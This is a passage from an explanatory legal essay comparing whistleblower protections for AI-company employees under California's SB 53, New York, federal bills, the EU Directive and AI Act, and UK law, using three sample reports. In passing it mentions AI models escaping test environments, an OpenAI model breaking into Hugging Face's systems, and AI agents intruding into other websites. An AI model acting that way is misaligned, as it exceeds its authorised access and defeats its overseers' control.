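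SB 53 may also help an employee sooner than most of the general laws. A court can issue a temporary order, for example to reinstate a dismissed evaluator, if there is reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the whistleblower rules. The court must consider whether the company's conduct would deter her colleagues from using their rights, and the order stays in force if the company appeals. She could therefore return to work without waiting years for a judgment, though the order would not stop the release she had warned about.

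### The mandatory internal process

Large frontier developers must also provide a "reasonable internal process" through which covered employees can report anonymously. An employee may use it if she believes in good faith that the company's activities pose a danger covered by the Act, or that the company has violated the transparency rules. The company must update her every month on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors.

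A company that has to send monthly updates to an anonymous whistleblower needs a way to both receive messages and reply, such as a web portal where the whistleblower logs in with a code. A box for anonymous letters would not be enough because the company couldn't use it to reply.

The timetable may be too slow for the decisions employees worry about. If an evaluator reports a skipped test at the start of a quarter, the directors might not hear of it for almost three months, and by then the model could be in wide use. The company may tell them sooner but does not have to. If the evaluator accuses a director, the company does not have to share the report with that director, though the Act does not expressly forbid sharing it.

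An employee needs only good faith to use the Act's reporting process, but the ban on retaliation requires reasonable cause. Someone who sincerely but unreasonably fears a catastrophe may therefore file a report and have no legal protection if the company works out who she is. The Act does not define a "reasonable" process or require an independent investigator, so the executives who approved a release could in principle supervise the inquiry into it.

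The $1 million penalty does not apply directly to a company that fails to provide the internal reporting process, because it covers only certain breaches of the transparency rules. An employee could sue, and the court could award her legal fees if she won. If the company had described the process in its safety framework, the Attorney General might be able to seek the penalty, because failing to provide the process would then breach the framework.

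### Is SB 53 too narrow?

Ganz and Koch (2026), in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, object that SB 53 protects warnings only about particular kinds of catastrophe. Koch founded the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports people inside AI companies who want to raise concerns. He and Ganz would prefer to protect reports of any danger to public health, public safety or national security, however it arises. If legislators insist on a threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, Ganz and Koch would at least remove the list of behaviours that limits which catastrophes count. This seems right, because AI's risks are hard to predict. An insider might be the first to notice a danger that nobody foresaw in 2025, and that danger may not fit a list written that year.

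Sayidali and colleagues, who include Ganz and Koch, also criticise the numerical threshold. The escape of OpenAI's model into Hugging Face's systems illustrates the problem. An employee who foresaw the break-in could have warned of a cyberattack without human oversight, which is on SB 53's list. But to be protected for reporting that danger, she would also have needed reasonable cause to expect mass casualties or $1 billion of damage. Otherwise, she would have had to argue that OpenAI was violating its safety framework.

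The legislature had reasons to keep the Act narrow. In its findings, it cited the need to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", but acknowledged that smaller developers may need further legislation later. It also faced resistance from industry groups. Before the Act passed, a California State Assembly committee analysis listed TechNet, a technology trade association, among those who opposed the bill unless legislators amended it.

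Concern for small companies can justify the computing and revenue thresholds, but it doesn't explain why employees at the same large company should have different rights. One possible explanation is that safety staff are better able to judge whether a danger is real. But if the law covered all employees, the requirement of reasonable cause would still exclude an unsupported guess by someone in marketing, without excluding a well-documented warning from an engineer on another team. Another possible explanation is that a broader law would put more trade secrets at risk, as Bullock and Arnold warned. That risk seems modest because SB 53 protects only reports to government and to people inside the company, and it exempts employees' reports from California's public records law.

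### New York and Illinois

New York has also passed a frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois has passed SB 315. Employees in both states already have broader protection for reports of danger than SB 53 offers, because their states' general whistleblower laws cover substantial and specific dangers. A researcher in New York who makes report C does not have to predict 50 casualties, show that the model would act alone, or prove that safety is part of her job.

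The RAISE Act may still help her indirectly. Section 740 protects reports of violations of any law, so each new duty that New York places on developers adds a kind of violation that employees can report with protection. The same thing happened in California when SB 53 made safety frameworks binding.

### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Three Republican and three Democratic U.S. senators introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025. The bill would bar employers in every state from retaliating against anyone who reports an "AI violation" or an "AI security vulnerability". Unlike SB 53, it has no computing or revenue threshold, so it would cover small start-ups as well as OpenAI.

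An AI violation is either any violation of federal law "related to or committed during" the development, deployment or use of AI, or a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. Sayidali and colleagues point out that courts applying the phrase "substantial and specific danger" to federal employees have not required them to show that a catastrophe was coming.

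The bill's wording is slightly narrower than a general right to report dangers, because the company must also have failed to respond. Suppose an evaluator discovers that a model can attack a power grid and tells her manager the same day, before the company has had time to respond. A court would probably hesitate to leave her unprotected, since the bill plainly aims to encourage internal reports. Congress could remove the doubt by protecting reports of the danger itself.

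An AI security vulnerability is a lapse in security that could allow someone, including a foreign government, to acquire state-of-the-art AI technology by theft or other means. An engineer could report that too many people have access to the weights of a new model, without showing that the lapse was illegal or that the model was dangerous. But the definition probably doesn't cover a model that breaks out of its test environment, so an employee worried about that would have to rely on the rule about dangers.

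The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors, so it would protect self-employed testers, whom § 1102.5 may leave out. The original version already included contractors, although Sayidali and colleagues credit a later version with adding them. The bill forbids retaliation by whoever pays a person for their work, so an outside testing firm could not dismiss an employee for reporting a danger, but the AI company might still be able to end its contract with the firm.

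She could report to a supervisor, a colleague with authority to deal with the problem, a regulator, a law enforcement agency, or any member or committee of Congress. The list again omits the press. Internal reports would have the same protection as external ones, so she would not have to report outside the company to be protected, as she must under Dodd-Frank after *Digital Realty*.

The bill protects only a "lawful act" of reporting, which may be a problem if the evidence contains trade secrets. Federal law gives immunity for disclosing a trade secret to the government to report a suspected violation of law. The bill would count a company's failure to respond to a danger as an "AI violation" without making it illegal. In report C, a researcher who sent the full technical evaluation to a regulator might therefore have no immunity, and the company could argue that her disclosure was unlawful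 and so not protected by the bill.

### Complaints and remedies under the federal bill

The complaint procedure would be much like the one in Sarbanes-Oxley. An employee would first file with the Secretary of Labor, and could go to federal court if the Secretary had not issued a final decision within 180 days.

Whistleblowers may have much less time to file a claim than the six years Legal 500 says the bill gives them. The six years are one of several limits on going to court, and an employee can't go to court until she has complained to the Secretary. The bill sets no deadline for that complaint, but it borrows its procedure from the law that protects airline workers, which allows only 90 days. If that deadline carried over, an employee who waited six months for legal advice might lose her claim.

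An employee who won her case would get much the same remedies as under Sarbanes-Oxley, except that she would receive twice her lost pay, as under Dodd-Frank. The bill would not offer whistleblowers the kind of rewards that the SEC sometimes pays.

The value of these remedies would depend heavily on whether courts count equity as pay, and the bill does not mention equity. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported figures in which median pay for engineers at Anthropic is about $557,000 a year, 44–57% of it equity. If a court counted only the cash portion, double pay for one lost year would be about $480,000 to $620,000. If it included the equity, the figure would be about $1.1 million. Ganz and Koch think employees can probably recover lost equity under existing case law, but they want legislators to say so explicitly.

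Under the bill, no agreement, policy or condition of employment could waive an employee's rights or force her into private arbitration before she sought a remedy. The ban on retaliation also extends to the terms of "post-employment", which might cover threats to a former employee's vested equity, such as those OpenAI once made.

Unlike SB 53, the bill would not require companies to create an internal channel, send updates or tell employees about their rights. The two laws would therefore work better together than either would alone.

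### The three sample reports under the new laws

| Does the law protect her? | Report A: executives deceive investors | Report B: the company skips a promised safety test | Report C: a lawful but dangerous release |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, for a covered employee | No, but § 1102.5 does | Yes, at a large frontier developer | Probably, if the possible harm is large enough and the model would act largely alone |
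| § 1102.5 after SB 53, for other employees in California | Yes | Yes, at a large frontier developer | No, unless she reasonably but mistakenly believes that it is illegal |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, if Congress passes it | Probably, if the fraud is connected to AI | Only if she reasonably believes that it violates federal law or ignores a specific danger | Probably, if she reasonably believes that the safeguards are inadequate |

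SB 53 is most useful for report B, and the federal bill for report C. The federal bill helps less with report B because no federal law currently requires a company to follow its safety framework, and using the bill's rule about dangers involves the same difficulty as in New York. In report C, her colleagues' belief that anyone could get around the safeguards is good evidence that the company has not responded appropriately.

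### Will Congress pass the bill?

The bill has attracted support but made little progress. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups wrote in support to Bill Cassidy, who chairs the committee with jurisdiction over the bill, the Senate Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions Committee. In June 2026, Senators Chuck Grassley and Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. Sayidali and colleagues thought this gave the proposal its best chance of a vote.

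In late September, Grassley tried to pass the bill itself by unanimous consent. This procedure avoids debate and a recorded vote, but a single senator can stop it by objecting. According to Legal 500, the bill was still pending on 5 November.

The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then lapses. If the protections do not become law first, through the defence bill or some other route, their supporters will have to reintroduce them in the new Congress. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November and that voters were very concerned about AI, though it is unclear what legislation will follow. Half of the bill's original sponsors were Democrats, so the change of majority need not hurt it, but its supporters will still have to persuade a new committee chairman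 to take it up.

### The FRONTIER Act and state protections

A different federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), could weaken the protection that Californian employees already have. It began as part of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published in June 2026. That draft had a subtitle on transparency, independent verification and whistleblower protections. Obernolte and Trahan then split it into separate bills, and the *FRONTIER Act*, which covers catastrophic risk, has no whistleblower provision.

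The omission is odd because the FRONTIER Act would rely on employees' honesty. Large developers would have to give outside auditors access to their records and staff, but nothing in the bill would prohibit a company from firing an employee who told an auditor that a safety test never took place. Obernolte also co-sponsors the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, according to Legal 500, so he may have expected Congress to deal with retaliation in that bill.

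The FRONTIER Act would also stop states from enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for incident reporting, outside audits, or the disclosure of information about catastrophic risks. Trahan's office told Saxena (*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026) that the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) likewise concluded that the June draft could displace all three. SB 53 is already in force, so one could argue that its obligations are not "new".

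The FRONTIER Act would leave Section 1102.5 in force, because the Act spares general laws that do not target AI developers. SB 53's ban on retaliation does target them, so it would survive only if it falls outside the three areas. It probably does, because the FRONTIER Act refers to disclosure and reporting "by a developer", and an employee who warns the Attorney General is usually acting on her own behalf. SB 53's internal process also seems to fall outside the three areas, although a company might argue that its monthly updates are a form of disclosure. A court would have to decide whether the Act overrides either provision of SB 53.

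Report B is the most exposed to the change. If California could no longer enforce its rules on safety frameworks, a covered employee might have no violation of those rules to report. But the FRONTIER Act would also require large developers to follow their frameworks. California's general whistleblower law, § 1102.5, protects reports of federal violations too, so she would regain protection under that law. If Congress also passed the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, employees in every state could report a developer's failure to follow its framework as a violation of federal law.

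The FRONTIER Act would give developers at least a year after it became law to publish a framework and begin following it, but its limits on state law have no such delay. During that time, a company that skipped a test it had promised might still break neither state nor federal rules on frameworks. Congress could avoid this by delaying the limits until the federal duties begin, or by expressly preserving state whistleblower protections.

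None of this is about to become law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees on 23 July. In September, Obernolte told Saxena that he hoped for a hearing in November and that a combined AI package might be ready for a vote in December. Like the whistleblower bill, the FRONTIER Act will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before January.

### What AIWI wants to change

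Besides broadening the definition of danger, Ganz and Koch want to protect more people, including contractors, former employees, job applicants, board members, and outside firms that assess severe risks, along with those firms' staff. They would also protect people who help a whistleblower and people whom the company wrongly suspects of being one. Because they want to cover more people, they would repeat the existing right to report violations of law in any new AI statute. Bullock and Arnold had called this redundant in California, which is largely true for employees, but it would extend the right to outside testers who do not have it now.

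Ganz and Koch also want every law to protect reports that employees make as part of their jobs, as § 1102.5 does. In some other states, a company can still argue that an evaluator who reports bad results is not a whistleblower because reporting them is part of the job.

Some proposals respond to pressures that are particularly strong at AI companies. Many employees there are not US citizens and can lose their right to stay in the country if they lose their jobs. Ganz and Koch would let such an employee remain temporarily if there was reasonable cause to believe that the wrongdoing she reported had occurred. Only Congress could provide this, because states do not control immigration. Ganz and Koch would also set fines for retaliation as a proportion of revenue, since a company can treat a fixed fine as a business expense. They would make individual managers criminally liable as well. That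 might deter managers more than a fine the company pays, but it could also make them afraid to dismiss an underperforming employee who had once complained.

Ganz and Koch keep SB 53's monthly updates and quarterly reports for internal channels, but want the process to be independent of executives and the legal team, preferably under the board's control. Ideally, employees could also use it to reach the board directly. These changes would address SB 53's failure to specify who investigates and let a director hear about a skipped test before the next quarterly report.

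Ganz and Koch call whistleblower protections "extremely effective", citing a finding that they uncover 40% of fraud in other industries, compared with 16.5% for internal audits. Figures like these show how useful insiders' information is, but don't measure how much of it came to light because of legal protection. Some people would have spoken up anyway. Fraud also usually leaves financial records of a kind that a dangerous AI model does not.

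Ganz and Koch do not ask American legislators to protect public disclosure, because they consider such protection unprecedented in the United States. Even AIWI's model law would therefore leave out the last request in the "Right to Warn" letter. Ganz and Koch acknowledge that international best practice protects public disclosure in cases of urgent or grave public danger, or when wrongdoing persists without a response.

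## How do the European Union and the United Kingdom protect AI workers?

The European Union already protects some of the public disclosures that Ganz and Koch left out of their American proposals. Its *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), usually called the Whistleblower Directive, sets minimum standards that every member state had to write into its own law by December 2021. An employee in Paris therefore relies on French law, which may protect her more than the Directive requires but not less.

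### Whom and what the Directive covers

The Directive covers almost anyone who learns of a breach through work. It lists employees, self-employed people, shareholders, board members, volunteers, trainees, and people who work for contractors and suppliers. It also covers former workers, and job applicants who learn of a breach while being recruited. It therefore protects self-employed testers and the staff of outside evaluation firms more clearly than California's laws, which may leave them out.

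Protection also covers colleagues who help a whistleblower and the organisation she works for. Retaliation includes cancelling a contract for services. If an AI company dropped a testing firm because one of the firm's evaluators had reported a problem, the firm might have its own claim. The pending US federal bill may not give the firm such a claim.

The Directive covers only breaches of EU law in listed areas, such as financial services, product safety, public health, consumer protection, data protection and network security. Unlike New York's § 740, it has no general category for dangers. But its definition of a breach includes lawful conduct that would "defeat the object or the purpose" of the rules in those areas, so exploiting a loophole can count as a breach.

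The whistleblower must have reasonable grounds to believe that her information is true and falls within the Directive's scope. The information can be a reasonable suspicion, and it can concern a breach that is very likely but has not happened yet. For example, an engineer who learns that managers intend to skip a test that EU law requires can report the plan before they carry it out.

The Directive does not settle how far its rights apply outside Europe. Because it works through national law, a researcher in San Francisco who warned a European regulator could find it hard to enforce these rights against her Californian employer. Many of the people with the most important information are in that position.

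### Article 87 of the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, came after the Directive and is not on the Directive's original list. Article 87 of the Act, which took effect on 2 August 2026, applies the Directive to reports of infringements of the Act and to the people who make them.

Before that date, the Directive protected an AI worker only if her report concerned one of the areas on its list. A report that a company had trained a model on unlawfully obtained personal data would have qualified, as would a report that it had broken EU rules on network security. A report that a model could help someone make a weapon was less likely to qualify unless the company had also broken, for example, a product-safety rule. Member states could protect reports on more subjects under their own laws.

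The AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025. Because of the delay, for the first twelve months Article 87 did not protect employees who reported breaches of those duties.

The most important of these duties for safety staff apply to developers of the most capable general-purpose models. These developers must evaluate their models and assess and mitigate "systemic risks", meaning risks serious enough to affect public health, safety or society across the EU. A danger that American law mostly leaves to the company's judgment can therefore fall under EU law, and employees can report it under Article 87.

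### The internal channel, step by step

Every private company with at least 50 workers must have an internal channel. The threshold applies to each legal entity, so a small European subsidiary of a large American developer may fall below it. The company can run the channel itself or pay an outside firm to do so. It must:

1. Keep the whistleblower's identity confidential and stop unauthorised staff from seeing her report.
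2. Acknowledge the report within seven days.
3. Give the case to an impartial person or department, who follows it up diligently and stays in contact with her.
4. Tell her within three months of the acknowledgement what the company has done or plans to do, and why.
5. Explain clearly how to report to the authorities instead.

If an evaluator reports a cancelled test on 1 March and the company acknowledges her report on 8 March, the company must answer her by 8 June. It could easily release the model before then. The deadline applies only to the answer, so the company may meet it by replying that it looked into the matter and disagrees with her.

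The Directive lets each member state decide whether companies must accept anonymous reports. If an anonymous whistleblower is later identified, the Directive protects her as if she had given her name. SB 53 is stricter about the internal process, which must allow anonymous reports and provide monthly updates.

### Going to an authority or to the public

Member states must encourage employees to use the internal channel first if the company can deal with the problem and the employees see no risk of retaliation, but cannot make this a condition of protection. An employee may go straight to her country's designated authority, which must also acknowledge her report within seven days and normally give feedback within three months, or within six if it can justify the delay. A report to an EU body counts as an external report, which matters because the EU's AI Office has its own reporting tool.

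The Directive protects public disclosure in two situations. In one, the employee has already reported to an authority, directly or after trying the company, and nobody has taken appropriate action within the time allowed. In the other, she has reasonable grounds to go public at once, for any of these reasons:

- The breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, for instance because the damage could be irreversible.
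- She risks retaliation if she reports to the authority.
- The authority is unlikely to deal with the breach effectively, perhaps because it is colluding with the company or because someone may destroy the evidence.

This comes close to the "Right to Warn" letter's request about going public as a last resort. The Directive goes further by letting an employee go public first in an emergency, but it falls short of the request because her disclosure must still reveal a breach of EU law. However urgent the danger, the Directive doesn't protect a scientist who tells a newspaper that a release is reckless but has no grounds to believe that it breaches EU law.

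### Proof, secrets and contracts

An employee who sues for retaliation has to show that she made a report and then suffered some harm, such as dismissal, a bad reference or an industry blacklist. The court must then presume that the report caused the harm, and the employer has to prove that it had "duly justified grounds". This helps with the problem that Sayidali and colleagues see in a recent dismissal at OpenAI. The company gave a reason unconnected with the executive's safety concerns, and they think almost nobody could prove that it was retaliation. Under the Directive, OpenAI would have had to prove its own account. (It might have succeeded.)

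The Directive also protects the use of secret documents more broadly than the US immunity for trade secrets does. A whistleblower who meets the Directive's conditions can lawfully disclose a trade secret, even publicly, if she reasonably believes this is necessary to reveal the breach. She is not liable for obtaining the information either, unless doing so was a crime in itself, such as hacking into a colleague's account.

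No contract can waive these rights. OpenAI's 2024 exit agreements could not have stopped a former employee from making a report that the Directive protects, and threatening to cancel her equity for making one would have counted as retaliation. The agreements could still have stopped her from criticising the company on subjects unrelated to a breach.

Two exceptions could affect AI companies that work with governments. The Directive does not override national rules on classified information, and it leaves national security to the member states. An engineer who discovers a dangerous flaw in a model built for an intelligence agency may have to rely entirely on national law.

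### What the Code of Practice adds

The European Commission published the voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* in July 2025 to help developers show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter commits signatories to promoting a "healthy risk culture" and lists signs of one. In a company with such a culture, staff use internal channels and managers act on what they report. The company tells workers about its whistleblower policy every year and makes the policy easy to find, for example on its website. It also does not retaliate against workers who give the authorities information that they reasonably believe to be true about systemic risks.

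The last item doesn't mention a breach, so a signatory that punished a researcher for telling the AI Office about a dangerous but lawful release would be acting against the Code, even if the Directive did not protect her. But the items are examples of a good culture, so a company could argue that its culture is good without meeting every one. The Code also gives the researcher no right to sue, and is most useful to her as something to show a regulator.

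### How well has the Directive worked?

The Directive gave the Commission until 17 December 2025 to assess the effects of the national laws and consider whether to extend them. The official statistics contain little information about internal channels, because member states have to send the Commission figures only on external reports, and only if they hold those figures centrally. They do not have to record how many people reported inside their companies or what happened to those people afterwards.

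Retaliation continues even in countries where reporting channels are compulsory. According to AIWI, some companies set up their systems badly, and others have adequate procedures that managers ignore. AIWI also says it has good reason to believe that several AI companies' internal policies breach the Directive. It offered to share the details privately but did not publish them, so outsiders cannot check the claim. The claim is plausible because most of these companies had not published their policies when AIWI made it, and a policy written for California could easily omit something the Directive requires, such as the three-month deadline or the instructions for contacting an authority.

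Ireland, where several large American technology companies have their European headquarters, is reviewing its whistleblower protection law. Loughlin (2026), in *Whistleblowers to be asked to share their views*, reports that the government will ask whistleblowers how the system works in practice. Their answers could be more informative than the statistics, though people who were too afraid to report are hard to reach through a public consultation.

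### What UK law protects

The Directive doesn't bind the United Kingdom, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters. British protection comes from the Employment Rights Act 1996, which Parliament amended in 1998 to cover whistleblowing. A worker must reasonably believe that her disclosure is in the public interest and that it tends to show wrongdoing of a listed kind. Paris Smith's *Whistleblowing Protections* (2026) gives the list:

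- a criminal offence
- failure to comply with a legal obligation
- a miscarriage of justice
- danger to someone's health and safety
- damage to the environment
- a cover-up of any of these

In April 2026, the government added sexual harassment as a separate category. The wrongdoing can be past, present or likely in the future.

The Act protects workers who report dangers to health and safety even when the danger is legal, which makes it broader than most American statutes. Someone who reports a severe risk from AI should rarely have trouble meeting the public interest test. According to Stephenson Harwood's *The UK Government’s New Consultation On Whistleblowing* (2026), tribunals applying this test consider how many people the wrongdoing affects, how serious it is, which interests are at stake and who is responsible.

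The word "likely" may cause more difficulty. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a one in twenty chance that a new model will cause mass deaths. She doesn't believe the deaths are likely, but she could argue that exposing millions of people to that chance already endangers them, as a speeding driver endangers pedestrians even if he will probably miss them. That seems the better reading, but a tribunal would have to agree.

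The Act covers employees, agency workers, trainees and some other groups, but not everyone who is self-employed. Legal 500's *What The Government's Consultation On Whistleblowing Reform Could Mean For Employers* (2026) explains that a dismissed whistleblower qualifies for compensation from her first day on the job, and that the amount has no upper limit. Without a cap, a tribunal has more room to compensate an AI researcher for lost equity.

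### Reports to "prescribed persons"

A British worker can report to a "prescribed person", one of more than 90 regulators and other bodies on an official list, without reporting internally first. The UK government's *Whistleblowing for prescribed persons* states that she must reasonably believe that the matter falls within that body's remit and that her information and any allegations are "substantially true". She doesn't have to meet these requirements if she reports only to her employer.

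An evaluator whose tests show that a model gives accurate instructions for growing a pathogen can reasonably believe that her results are substantially true. If she adds that releasing the model will kill thousands of people, she may be unable to support that claim. She is safer reporting what she measured and explaining why it worries her. The rule about remit could be harder to satisfy, because the familiar bodies on the list, such as the tax authority and the financial regulator, have no obvious responsibility for a model that attacks power grids.

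The Act also protects some disclosures to other people, including journalists, but on stricter conditions. One is that going to them must be reasonable in the circumstances.

### No general duty to have a channel

Except for certain regulated financial firms, British employers have no legal duty to adopt a whistleblowing policy, keep a report confidential, investigate it or tell the worker what happened, according to Legal 500's *Whistleblowing Reform* (2026). Government guidance only encourages some of this. An AI company in London could comply with whistleblowing law without having a reporting channel, provided that it never punished anyone for a protected disclosure.

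A dismissed employee can ask a tribunal for interim relief, which usually means her employer keeps paying her until the tribunal decides the case. She has only seven days to apply and may not yet have a lawyer.

### The 2026 consultation

The UK government is considering changes to most of these rules. Its consultation, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Whistleblowing* (2026), opened on 12 October and closes on 8 January 2027. In *UK Government Launches Consultation On Whistleblowing Reform* (2026), Littler Mendelson expects the government to respond in 2027, so any change in the law will not come soon.

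Withers' *The UK Government Consults On Potential Changes To Whistleblowing Law* (2026) reports that the government is asking whether the existing categories of wrongdoing are sufficient to capture new risks from AI to public safety, national security and critical infrastructure. Public safety seems the best covered of these, because the existing categories include danger to people's health and safety. Coverage of national security is more doubtful. An engineer might find that a company guards its model weights so poorly that a foreign government could copy them. If she can say that theft is likely, she could report it as a likely crime, but if she can say only that it is possible, she may have no category to rely on. The "AI security vulnerability" category in the American bill was written for this case, and a similar one would close the gap in Britain.

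The government is also asking whether to make whistleblowing procedures compulsory for public bodies and for private employers with 50 or more employees. It could follow the EU and require secure channels, an acknowledgement within seven days, an impartial handler and feedback within three months. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Government Launches Consultation On Whistleblowing Regime* (2026) calls this option the Irish model. A lighter version would copy the rules for financial firms, which require a proper assessment and feedback where appropriate. Under either version, companies would have to assess every report but would not have to formally investigate all of them. Companies that failed to comply could face civil penalties, possibly imposed by a government body. The remaining option is to improve the guidance without changing the law.

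The stricter version seems better for AI companies because a rule that requires feedback only "where appropriate" lets the company decide when to say nothing. Safety staff often can't tell whether silence means managers are dealing with a problem or ignoring it. Confidentiality also matters. Legal 500 cites survey data from the consultation in which 36% of workers saw the risk to confidentiality as the main deterrent to reporting.

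The government may also make external reports easier by removing the requirement that reports to prescribed persons be substantially true and doubling the time limit for seeking interim relief to 14 days. It thinks some self-employed people have a stronger case for protection than volunteers do, which could help independent testers. It prefers an AI-assisted tool that helps workers find the right regulator over an "Office of the Whistleblower" that would receive reports and pass them on. The tool would be cheaper, but it can't help if no regulator is responsible for the danger.

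### The three sample reports in Europe

The table assumes that the employee works in the EU or in Great Britain and reports to her employer or to a suitable authority.

| Does the law protect her? | Report A: executives deceive investors | Report B: the company skips a promised safety test | Report C: a lawful but dangerous release |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Directive with Article 87 | Yes, if she reasonably believes that it breaches EU financial rules | Yes, if she reasonably believes that the AI Act required the test | Only if she reasonably believes that the release breaches the AI Act or defeats its purpose |
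| UK Employment Rights Act | Yes | Only if she reasonably believes that it breaks a legal obligation or endangers people | Probably, as a danger to health and safety |

Report A has slightly weaker protection in the EU than in the United States. Deceiving a private company's investors may be a crime under national law without breaching any EU rule. The employee would then depend on her country having extended protection beyond the Directive's minimum.

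The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them for systemic risks, so the employee in report B could reasonably believe that releasing one of these models without its biological test breaks that rule. However, the Act doesn't make every promise in a safety framework a legal duty. A British employee making the same report would have no equivalent rule to cite, and would struggle to show a danger for the same reason an employee in New York would.

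Report C assumes that the company has broken no law, which is harder to assume in the EU. If the company's own staff think anyone could get around its safeguards, the researcher has reasonable grounds to believe that it has failed to mitigate a systemic risk. She could be protected even if she is wrong about the law. In Britain she can report the danger itself without making that argument.

### Compulsory channels and remedies after retaliation

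Most of the American laws give an employee a claim once her employer has retaliated against her. The EU does too, but it also requires companies to have a process for handling reports before anyone makes one. The difference has narrowed since SB 53 began requiring large frontier developers in California to have an internal process. The Directive's requirement still covers far more people, including a product manager at a company with 60 employees.

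A reporting channel can prevent harm, while compensation comes only afterward. If an impartial handler receives a report about a skipped test in time, the company can run the test before the release, and nobody needs to sue. This depends on the company taking the report seriously, which a deadline can't guarantee. Continuing retaliation in Europe suggests that some companies don't take reports seriously.

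A compulsory reporting channel also makes the remedy easier to use. An employee in the EU who wants the court to presume retaliation must first prove that she made a report. The company must acknowledge her report within seven days, which gives her dated evidence. An engineer in London who raised the same concern in a conversation with her manager might have no evidence for a tribunal except her own memory. Legal 500 warns British employers that documented procedures and deadlines would give tribunals a benchmark for judging how they handled a concern. That benchmark would help an employee even if the channel had failed to fix the problem she reported.

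## Who outside the company can receive a report and act on it?

A dated record and a legal presumption help an employee after someone punishes her for reporting a danger. Addressing the danger itself requires a recipient who understands her evidence and has the power to act on it. Bullock and Arnold told California's working group that how the state handles a report may matter even more than protection from retaliation, and suggested a dedicated hotline or office for AI whistleblowers. California hasn't created one and instead divides the work between two existing offices.

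### California's Attorney General

The Attorney General runs a hotline for whistleblowers in every industry, and SB 53 lets covered employees use it to report AI risks. The office is supposed to refer calls to the authority responsible for the subject, but there is no obvious place to refer a call about catastrophic AI risk. No federal authority has established jurisdiction over such risks, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*.

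The Attorney General can do the most about report B, in which the company skips a promised safety test. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), as enacted, only the Attorney General can seek the civil penalty.

Report C concerns a lawful but dangerous release, so there is no violation to sue over, and the Institute for Law & AI thinks the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene. The Attorney General may still pass a covered employee's report to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or another state agency, after weighing the risks to trade secrets and national security. The researcher's evidence could reach people who can change the law, though probably long after the release.

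SB 53 doesn't expressly require the Attorney General to keep a whistleblower's identity confidential, which may discourage people from reporting to that office. From 2027 the Attorney General must publish an anonymised annual summary of covered employees' reports, leaving out anything that would compromise their confidentiality. The summaries may give outsiders their first idea of how often AI employees use the law.

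### The Office of Emergency Services

Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* links to a portal where the public can also report incidents confidentially. The office must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review those from the public.

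Large developers also send the office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. An employee's report could be valuable because officials could compare it with what her company had told them.

The portal is a poor place for report C. Most critical safety incidents involve harm that has already happened, while the researcher is warning about harm that hasn't. She could also lose her legal protection by using it. SB 53 protects a warning about a lawful danger if it goes to the Attorney General or a federal authority, but the Office of Emergency Services is neither. (Section 1102.5 does protect a report of a violation sent there, since the office is a government agency.)

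A report that reaches the right office may still have little effect, because that office has no clear power to make a company change its behavior. The Institute for Law & AI wants both California offices to gain specialist expertise and work closely together.

### New York's Attorney General

On 17 September 2026, New York's Attorney General, Letitia James, urged workers who knew of "dangerous" or potentially unlawful conduct in AI development to report it to the state (Gurrieri, 2026, *NY AG Seeks Tips From Workers On AI Firms' Unsafe Activity*). They can do so confidentially through a secure portal. Her request is consistent with § 740 of the state's labour law, which protects reports of violations and of some dangers that break no law.

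James's power to act still depends mostly on whether a law was broken. According to a summary for companies on Mondaq, her office has said it may use the SHIELD Act, a state law that requires reasonable data security, and the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, under which it says it will seek civil remedies for hacking. From January 2027 she can also sue developers under the RAISE Act if they fail to disclose their safety measures or to report incidents promptly. An engineer who reveals that her company concealed a break-in by one of its models would give James grounds to act, but a researcher with report C might not.

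New York is further ahead on expertise. On 17 November, James announced an AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency Unit, which will enforce the RAISE Act and provide technical expertise for other investigations, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026). The unit appears to be the first state enforcement team devoted solely to AI. But ten days after the announcement, Legal 500's *NYAG’s New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026) reported that the office was still looking for attorneys to staff it.

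State attorneys general can also apply older laws to AI companies. Legal 500 notes that many states have sued AI companies over harmful chatbot conversations, and that a few have filed or are considering cases over AI agents that intruded into other organisations' websites. The states have generally relied on consumer protection law, which might also work for report B if the company had advertised its safety testing to customers.

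In September, the attorneys general of 23 states, including California and New York, wrote to congressional leaders that they were trying to hold AI companies to existing state laws but that "federal oversight is urgently needed". Formosa Deportiva's *23 states urge Congress to regulate AI* reproduces parts of the letter.

### The EU AI Office

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, has the most direct power over a dangerous model. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model, evaluate the model, ask the developer to restrict or withdraw it, and fine the developer for refusing. For report C, officials could in principle repeat the researcher's test.

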